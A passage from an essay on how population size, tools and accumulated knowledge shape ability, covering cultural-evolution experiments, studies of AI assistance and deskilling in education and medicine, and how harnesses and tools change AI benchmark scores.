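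Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model needs only a little copying of experts. If learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same. They cite field studies in which people learn first from their parents and later from more successful hunters or fishers. Henrich seems to have the better argument here, because it would be strange if nobody ever learned from the best hunter in the camp. He and his colleagues promised a separate paper on Tasmania and said that little in the theory depends on that case.

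### Tools on Pacific islands

Researchers can test the theory on many groups at once by comparing islands. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only between five and six times as many kinds of tools, so the benefit of additional people shrinks steeply as a population grows, as it does in Henrich's formula.

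Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies, including this one, that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Another of the eight, which covered 45 small farming and herding societies, also found that population mattered, but the other six did not. In four of those six, only environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food, was correlated with complex tools.

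Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures, when what matters is how many people share information. A small band that often meets its neighbours can learn from all of them. The criticism is fair, and it may explain why the theory did better on islands, where it is easier to tell who belongs to a group. But a proper test would then have to measure contact between groups, which is difficult to do for people who lived centuries ago.

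Larger societies also tend to have specialists, such as boatbuilders, who get better at their work because they do little else. Neither of the two favourable studies accounted for this. The island results may therefore reflect the division of labour more than the number of people to copy. Either way, the islanders' technology would depend on the people around them, which is a form of environmental leverage.

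### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid uncertainty about population size because researchers set the size of each group. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked groups of two to sixteen people to play a computer game where they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. At the start, the players saw how to make both, and they could then learn from one another. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep making both kinds. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, lists this among several results that support the models.

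Having more people to learn from doesn't always help. In a later experiment with 543 people, each participant folded a paper plane after seeing planes by one, two or four people from the previous round. The planes flew further from round to round only when participants saw one person's planes. Those who saw more people's planes had better ones to copy, but seemed to have trouble remembering and choosing among them. So a large group is useful only if its members can pick out what is worth copying, which takes some cognitive capacity.

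### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Derex and another group of colleagues in Lille tested whether people need to understand a device to improve it. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person in the chain.

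Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and more weight high on one side gives it a better start. These two effects are easy to confuse. After their attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average descent time fell from about 29 seconds to about 25, and the best possible setting took about 23. But scores on the prediction test hardly changed, at 4.6 out of 10 for the first people in the chains and 4.5 for the last. In another 14 chains, participants also wrote down a theory for their successor. Their wheels got no faster than those in the chains without theories, and people who inherited a theory about one cause of speed understood that cause better and the other one worse.

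This supports Boyd and colleagues, since the wheel improved even though its makers got no better at explaining it. But it doesn't show that thinking was unnecessary. The wheel's four weights had 12 positions each, giving 20,736 possible settings, and a chain of participants had only 25 attempts. Participants tended to try the kinds of settings that work well rather than choosing at random.

### The reply from technical reasoning

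François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that researchers studying human technology focus too much on social learning. They think this technology depends mainly on technical reasoning, the ability to work out what physical objects will do and to apply this in a new situation. This reasoning need not involve words, so someone may reason well about a wheel and still explain it badly.

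Osiurak's team in Lyon built its own version of the wheel, with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. The team replaced the ten questions with two tests of 24 questions, removed the option of answering that there was no difference, and tested a control group that had never used the wheel, according to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. This time, understanding increased along with speed. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) published the results in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* as a challenge to the view that social learning explains human technology.

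A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), then ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They found that participants' scores on a version of the Lille test were unrelated to how fast their wheels were. But participants' written theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

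That weakens the claim that understanding stayed the same in Lille, but it doesn't show that better understanding caused the faster wheels. People later in a chain inherited both better settings and someone else's theory, so the two could improve together even if the theory had no effect on the settings. Osiurak's data have the same problem, since people may learn why a good wheel is good by handling it. The Lyon team found that people who worked on the wheel without any predecessor learned something about it, which suggests that understanding at least grows with practice.

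All three experiments also gave people a finished device with four settings to adjust, so nobody had to invent anything. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022), Derex himself distinguishes improving a tool from finding a new way to make it. Some chimpanzees sharpen branches with their teeth and use them as spears. Even if they always copied the best biters, the points would reach a limit, because biting crushes the fibres of the wood. To make better points, a chimpanzee would have to try another method, such as scraping the wood with a stone.

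The history of an Inuit invention suggests how copying, accident and reasoning can combine. Boyd and colleagues describe how hunters in West Greenland got guns but could not fire them from kayaks, because the kayaks swung off course as soon as the hunters stopped paddling. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and were so embarrassed that they hid it below the waterline, where it happened to keep the kayak steady. Hunters kept improving it for another fifty years. Nobody planned the final design, but it began with a man who understood the problem and had an idea for solving it.

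### The long delay before modern technology

People with skeletons much like ours lived in Africa at least 200,000 years ago. Clear signs of modern behaviour, such as complex tools and ornaments, became common much later, and farming appeared only about 12,000 years ago. If brains as good as ours existed all along, most of their potential went unused for a very long time.

Kim Sterelny thinks people became modern in their behaviour once they could reliably teach the next generation what they knew. In *From hominins to humans* (2011), he rejects the explanation that the brain changed late in a way that left no trace in the skull. He notes that many supposedly modern skills appeared, vanished and appeared again, which is hard to explain by a lasting change in the brain.

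Others attribute the change to growing populations. Vaesen and colleagues reply that, according to some genetic estimates, the African population shrank between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, while the change was under way there. But estimates of population size in that period differ, and none is reliable enough to settle the question.

A simpler argument avoids most of these uncertainties. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, and for most of the time since, their descendants had little contact with the rest of the world. Aboriginal Australians today learn to fly aeroplanes and write software as other people do. Unless the necessary abilities evolved separately on different continents, their ancestors already had them when they arrived. Human brains could therefore have handled modern technology tens of thousands of years before anyone built it, and most of the growth in human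 power since then must have come from the tools and knowledge people accumulated.

### The same formula with a different brain

Henrich's model holds cognitive ability constant because he is comparing human groups. Ability still affects the result, since α and β depend on the learner as well as the technique. If a new kind of mind lost slightly less in copying, so that α/β fell from 9 to 8, it would need only 1,670 learners instead of 4,550 to maintain the same skill. A much worse copier, with a ratio of 20, would need about 270 million, far more than the number of chimpanzees alive at any time.

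These ratios are invented, but they show why the Polar Inuit case can't settle the argument between Chollet and Yudkowsky about better minds. Their experience is good evidence that people with ordinary human brains depend on inherited knowledge, but it doesn't show how quickly a more capable mind would have reinvented the kayak.

*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) is a theoretical study that addresses the effect of ability more directly. It concludes that animals with very poor information about the world give one another cues too unreliable to be worth following, while those with very good information hardly need to learn from others. Social learning takes hold reliably only between these extremes. If so, a mind far better than ours might depend less on its predecessors than we do. But people don't fit this pattern easily, because they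 are the most capable animals and also learn the most from one another. The paper attributes this partly to people continually changing their own environment. A more capable mind might do the same, and so could also have much to learn from others.

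## Experiments that equalise or remove people's tools

Getting their kayaks back changed the Polar Inuit's equipment without changing their brains. Psychologists have more often studied the reverse, people with much the same equipment but different minds.

### Test scores among people with similar tools

People who do the same job usually have similar training and equipment. If minds matter as well as tools, scores on mental tests should predict who does the job best. The scores do predict this, but less well than psychologists long believed. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general test scores and job performance at 0.51. A 2022 re-analysis of twentieth-century data gave 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a correlation of 0.22 across 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total.

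If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the test has a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of being in the top half at work, where r is the correlation. This comes to 67% for a correlation of 0.51 and 57% for 0.22, compared with 50% if the test were useless.

Part of the disagreement is about how to correct for applicants who weren't hired. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees differ little in ability, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among everyone who applied. Schmidt and Hunter raised their estimate to allow for this. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* sets out objections to how earlier researchers made such corrections. Other psychologists think the new estimates correct too little and should have taken account of how complex each job is. The uncorrected figure for this century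 is only 0.16, so the final estimate depends heavily on the correction.

Individual minds could still matter even if the lowest of these figures is correct, because hiring has already removed most of the people who could not do the job at all, and tests miss some useful mental qualities, such as patience with an angry customer.

Long-term studies of gifted children look at rarer achievements. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who did exceptionally well on a university admissions test by the age of 13. In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 of them, all in about the top 1% for ability, more than 25 years after the test. Among people with the same highest degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was true both of people with doctorates and of people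 with only a bachelor's or a master's degree.

This is good evidence that ability keeps mattering at the very top, even among people with equal qualifications, but weaker evidence about people with equal tools. Very promising students may get places in better laboratories, which would then account for some of the achievement attributed to their minds.

### Whether AI assistants narrow the gaps

Researchers can control access to an AI assistant much better than access to a good laboratory. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer chats. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), the 5,172 agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by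 30 to 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed.

The assistant had learned from records of earlier conversations, including those of the company's best agents. It probably passed some of their methods on to the other agents, so the novices were partly using their colleagues' knowledge. Henrich's learners do much the same when they copy the best hunter, but they have to identify the best hunter first.

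These agents had all passed the same hiring process. To compare people who differed more, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different amounts of education. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Some had an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without the assistant, but only 0.139 higher with it, about a quarter of the original gap. Scores among people with the assistant still varied considerably, so the gap did not narrow simply because everyone got full marks. The more educated participants also used the assistant somewhat better, for example by giving it more detailed instructions.

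Other studies found instead that AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got an AI business adviser. Average profits did not change significantly, but those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters more. The evidence on programmers conflicts. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found larger gains among the less experienced, whereas data on more than 160,000 developers showed gains mainly among the experienced. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, although they cover fewer workplaces.

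A support agent can send a suggested reply with little editing. An entrepreneur has to decide which suggestions suit her shop, and a bad choice costs her money. An AI assistant may therefore narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers when it supplies a skill the weaker ones lack, and widen it when the hard part is judging its advice. This explanation would fit most of these results, but few of the studies tested it directly. If it is right, a gap could shrink with one generation of AI and grow with the next, as the hard part of the job changes.

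Where the gap does narrow, the assistant is supplying an ability that better-educated or more experienced people already had. The narrowing is little evidence of what either group has learned, which has to be measured by testing people without the assistant.

### Practising with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions and then took an exam without help. One group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give teacher-written hints instead of solutions. A third group had no chatbot.

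| | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A more accurate model would have raised practice grades further, but the pupils might have learned even less because they would have had fewer mistakes to notice.

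The simplest explanation for the lower exam scores is that those chatbot users learned less than classmates who had spent the same sessions working problems out for themselves. They had not necessarily become worse at mathematics. The pupils with hints more than doubled their practice grades but did no better than anyone else in the exam, so nearly all of that improvement depended on having the chatbot.

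Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar drop after only about ten minutes. Adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems. Some of the adults had help from GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On three further problems, people who had used it got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who never had it.

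That first result was partly an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the unaided group but only six from the group with AI, where weak participants could pass by using the assistant's answers. In a second experiment they selected participants with a test beforehand, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%.

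Liu, Christian and colleagues also report that people who had asked the AI for answers directly did worst, getting 65% right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people who had the assistant and said they never used it got 89%, compared with 77% for the unaided group, although both groups had solved the problems without AI. The assistant can't have caused that difference, so people who choose to do without help evidently differ from those who ask for it, and the same may be true of people who ask for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same limitation, because participants chose whether to request AI help. Those who had requested it later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

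The participants would not have forgotten how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, but they had missed some practice and may have been annoyed to lose the assistant, especially as their pay did not depend on correct answers. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) makes this point about studies that withdraw help immediately. The review also describes an experiment in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, and those without it scored about 67%. Annoyance is a less likely explanation here because the quiz covered material that was new to everyone.

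### Students who learned more with AI

Using AI can also improve how people later perform without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half the laboratories were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students averaged 63.5% and the others 56.3%. A week later the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%.

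Most of the AI users asked the AI to explain things, and they spent less time writing and more time reading. Only 9% mainly had it write for them. These students handed in better essays on the first day but not a week later, when they had to write without help. They were few and had chosen to work this way, so the comparison is only suggestive. The fixed time limit probably matters more, because students at home could use the AI to finish early, and a tool that teaches more per minute might then still teach less per assignment.

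Results from whole university courses conflict too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 science and mathematics students whose lecturers designed their own AI tools with technical support. The students learned more, judging by exams they took without AI. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland that randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer an AI tutor to their classes. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with access to the tutor, and students in those sections participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

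The Maryland result is hard to interpret because only about 15% of students with access to the tutor ever opened it, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Across all courses, grades fell by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the tutor had affected only its users, their grades would have to have fallen by 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3% of the class, which is not credible. Students may have taken the tutor as permission to use other chatbots, or the instructors who got it may have happened to be stricter markers, which could easily occur with only 30 of them. The trial also tested the effect of offering a tool, not removing one. Because the tutor remained available during the course, the result tells us little about what students can do without it.

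### Doctors after AI assistance

Pupils who rely on a chatbot may never acquire a skill, so doctors with decades of practice provide a better test of whether a tool can erode one.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, looking only at examinations done *without* it. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

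Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the groups may have differed. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often than women, and this makes the fall more surprising. But Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which has a large effect on what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. If doctors could steer difficult cases towards the AI, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

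A Norwegian trial used a better sequence, following 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, across 5,013 examinations (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
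|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept over half of their improvement, but this disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no measurable change, and their data are not compatible with a decline as large as the Polish one. The two studies counted different things, though. The Norwegian measure leaves out very small adenomas, which the Polish doctors may have started to miss.

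*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) describes a Japanese study in which doctors' detection rates stayed higher for three years, even in examinations without AI. The letter also reports that the examinations with AI found fewer large adenomas and fewer cancers, perhaps because the system draws attention to trivial spots. It is still unclear whether a few months of AI assistance makes experienced doctors worse without it, and the effect of many years is even less certain. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that existing studies mostly measure immediate performance and short-term memory, and do not establish any lasting decline.

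The support agents occasionally lost their assistant when it broke down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had used it still worked faster during these failures than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

### What a loss after removal means

Suppose a driver is using a satnav in a strange city and it fails. If she gets lost, some of her ability to reach her destination was in the device, and her own sense of direction may be as good as ever. If she also gets lost in streets she used to know well, she has lost a skill of her own.

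To separate these cases, researchers need to know how well she found her way before she had the satnav, while she used it and after she stopped. They also need drivers who never had one, in case the streets have changed. The second experiment with fractions had all of this, but it took only about 15 minutes, hardly long enough for anyone to lose an old skill. The studies by Bastani and colleagues and by Contractor and Reyes had good comparison groups, but they used material that the students were still learning. The Norwegian trial measured the same doctors three times, but it had no doctors who went without AI throughout.

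A loss after removal therefore shows that the ability was partly in the tool, and sometimes that using the tool did some harm. It can't show whether the tool was part of the person's mind, because people lose abilities both when their brains are damaged and when the lights are switched off. Clark, who counts Otto's notebook as part of his memory, and Rupert, who counts it as only an aid, would both expect Otto to get lost without it.

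### Search engines and memory

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce mental work, such as writing an appointment in a diary instead of memorising it. Many people worry that search engines encourage too much of it. Much of this worry goes back to a 2011 paper in *Science* by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner.

In one of their experiments, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words were printed. They were slower with words such as "Google", as if the questions had made them think of looking things up. In 2018 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature* with larger samples, and this was one of the eight that failed to replicate.

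Another experiment in the 2011 paper has held up better when repeated. Participants typed facts into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who expected the computer to save the facts remembered fewer than those who expected it to erase them. Camerer's team did not repeat this experiment. In 2021 Jonathan Schooler and Benjamin Storm found the effect again, but only when participants had first seen that the computer saved things reliably.

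Forgetting a saved fact does not mean that a person's memory has got worse. In a 2015 experiment by Storm and Sean Stone, people studied one list of words and then another. They remembered the second list better if they had been able to save the first, because saving it freed some capacity for the second. Offloading memory this way is sensible as long as the saved file remains available.

### The abacus and the calculator

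In a 2016 essay, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute divided aids to thinking by how people perform once the aid is removed. He called an aid complementary if practice with it leaves people more able even without it, and gave the abacus as an example. He called an aid competitive if it does the work for them and leaves them no better, and probably worse, when they lose it. His examples included the pocket calculator and satnav.

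An abacus shows each digit of a number as a pattern of beads in its own column, and the user adds by moving beads. After enough practice, many users can picture the beads and move them in their heads, often twitching their fingers as they do. Experts can add long lists of numbers this way faster than most people can type them into a calculator. Calculator users have nothing comparable to picture, because the keys and screen don't show the steps in between.

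Mental abacus experts might be people who were already good at arithmetic. David Barner and colleagues tested this in India with 204 children, who were between five and seven at the start. They randomly assigned some of them to learn the mental abacus over three years, while the rest had extra conventional lessons. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not improve. The children who learned the technique best had started with a good memory for where things are. The training therefore gave children a useful skill for one kind of task, and that skill depended on a capacity they already had.

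Krakauer's distinction is useful, but it applies to ways of using a tool at least as much as to tools themselves. The two chatbots in the Turkish school were the same model with different instructions, yet only one left pupils behind their classmates. Someone can also study a satnav's route before setting out and then try to drive it from memory. A competitive aid may still be the better choice for a person who will always have it and has other things to learn, such as an accountant with a calculator.

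### Schooling and IQ

School is the clearest case of surroundings that raise what people can do alone. Brighter children tend to stay in education longer, so researchers have looked for people who got more schooling for some other reason. In the 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change at different times. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared men's scores on the army's intelligence test at about 19 and estimated in 2012 that each extra year of schooling had added 3.7 IQ points.

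Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people in 2018. Their estimates of the gain from one year of education depend on the method:

| How researchers separated schooling from ability | IQ points per year |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| Comparing people before and after a change in the law | 2.1 |
| Comparing children just either side of the age limit for starting school | 5.2 |

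The last method tests children while they are still at school, and some of the gain may fade afterwards. But studies of much older people still found effects. Even two points a year would be a large effect over a whole education if the gains kept adding up, though nobody knows whether the tenth year adds as much as the first.

People took the tests without books or notes, so these gains belong to the individual in a way that a chatbot's help does not. It is less certain that schooling raises g. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. Those with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern fitted improvements in particular skills better than a rise in g. This may not matter much for what people can do, since someone who gets better at many separate kinds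 of thinking can handle a wider range of tasks whether or not g has risen.

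## AI systems tested with and without tools

Testing what a language model can do alone is harder than testing a person without notes or a phone, because the model can do very little by itself. It takes in text or images and produces text. Other software, called the harness, has to send it the question, run any program it writes and return the result.

On a long task, the harness works in a loop. It sends the model instructions, a list of tools and a record of the task so far. The model returns an answer or a request, such as to search the web or run a few lines of code. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. When the record gets too long for the model to take in, the harness has to drop or shorten parts of it.

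### What the harness throws away

A model's score can depend heavily on what the harness discards. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

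OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later ran GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

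| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the other, where the lowest score was 34 points above the standard harness's best. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out, and also warns against a comparison TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses.

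A fairer comparison changes one thing at a time. With the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the official score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. With reasoning preserved, the same change added about 60 points. The better harness added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's at maximum effort. These figures are rough because Sol's scores with and without preserved reasoning come from the public games, while Astra's come from a restricted set. The standard harness may also have changed between July and September. Still, the newer model seems to have made more difference than the better harness.

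The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the harness that preserves reasoning is closer to their conditions in this respect. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The leaderboard will now show results from both harnesses.

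In a third arrangement, Astra could also run code, and it wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

### Search engines and code

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it published several models' scores on the exam with and without web search and the ability to run code.

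| | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 49% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 53% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 51% | 7 |

Anthropic's Opus is a stronger model than its Sonnet, and it scored 7 points higher without tools and 4 points higher with them. If power were simply capacity multiplied by leverage, tools should have widened this gap. They probably narrowed it because Sonnet could look up some of the facts that Opus already knew. Tools made more difference than the choice between these two models. They also changed the ranking, with Gemini ahead when the models had no tools and Opus ahead when they did.

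Scores differ more between models released further apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives exam results only with tools, lists Astra at 57.2%, Claude Opus 5 at 63.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. Fable 5.1 came out in September and scored 12 points higher than Opus 4.6 did in February. So about seven months of progress at Anthropic raised the score by nearly as much as search and code had raised it for Opus 4.6, though some of that progress may have been in the search tools.

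Some of the gain from web search may come from models finding the exam's questions and answers online rather than from reasoning. Developers try to prevent this by blocking certain sites. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes the blocklist it used for the exam.

The gains can be much larger on practical tasks. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 prompts about real PDF documents, Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% under strict marking, about five points more than the previous best model, GPT-5.5. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an internal harness raises the score to 72.7%, and Python tools raise it to 87.6%. If all three figures use the same marking, which is not certain, the harness and tools together added about 58 points.

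Models given the same tools can differ in how much they use them. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a test of 161 questions about scientific images that let every model run code and inspect the images closely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. More intelligent models tended to make fewer calls. Heavy use of a tool is not a sign of skill with it, because a model that keeps measuring an image may be making up for failing to see what another model sees at once.

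### Language models with a body

A humanoid robot lets a language model handle tools made for human hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could write notes and code as it went. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room and layout, and started every scene with only its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. They all had the same robot and the same amount of practice, so most of the difference presumably comes from the models.

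Astra made no mistakes when it played melodies on a toy piano, did sums on an abacus or fitted a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry to end up in the washing machine, though any of them could write good instructions for doing the laundry. Baumann had expected an AI to learn easily from Wikipedia but to lack the know-how that nobody has written down, and handling wet or crumpled cloth is a good example.

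Models are improving quickly at some robot tasks. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The arms were no better, so the gain came from the model. The newer model could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

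Better equipment can improve the same model's performance even more. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested older models on a simulated robot arm with tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose every movement themselves, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then added a small red cross that the model could move around the camera image to identify what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Coloured distance maps contain much the same information but hardly helped, so the form of a tool can matter as much as the information it provides.

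Berman and colleagues also gave the models a ready-made controller, a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. A language model could accept, change or replace each movement the controller proposed. All the models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly. But on 40 familiar tasks, every model did worse than the controller alone, because the models overruled it when they shouldn't have. The best models sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that the controller could never complete, and general intelligence ought to matter most in such unfamiliar situations.

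Models are also too slow to balance a legged robot by setting its joints directly. This takes about 83 commands a second, and a model needs at least two and a half seconds for one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the models chose their commands, which is impossible with a real robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, also lists slow responses among the current limits of such systems, but its author suspects engineers can overcome them.

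### Where a definition puts the calculator

Definitions of general intelligence give different amounts of credit for tools. Shane Legg, who later helped to found DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, as simple patterns do in Solomonoff induction. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but a small example shows how a calculator affects it.

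Suppose an agent is bad at multiplication. In environment A it has to answer multiplication questions, and it earns a reward of 0.1. Environment B has the same questions and a calculator on the desk. The agent knows how to use the calculator, so it earns 0.9. Let the description of A take 10 bits and that of B 13 bits, though real descriptions would be much longer. A then has 2³, or eight, times the weight of B. With B's weight as the unit, the two environments contribute

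8 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.7

to the agent's score. If engineers now build a calculator into the agent, it earns 0.9 in both environments, and they contribute

8 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9 = 8.1.

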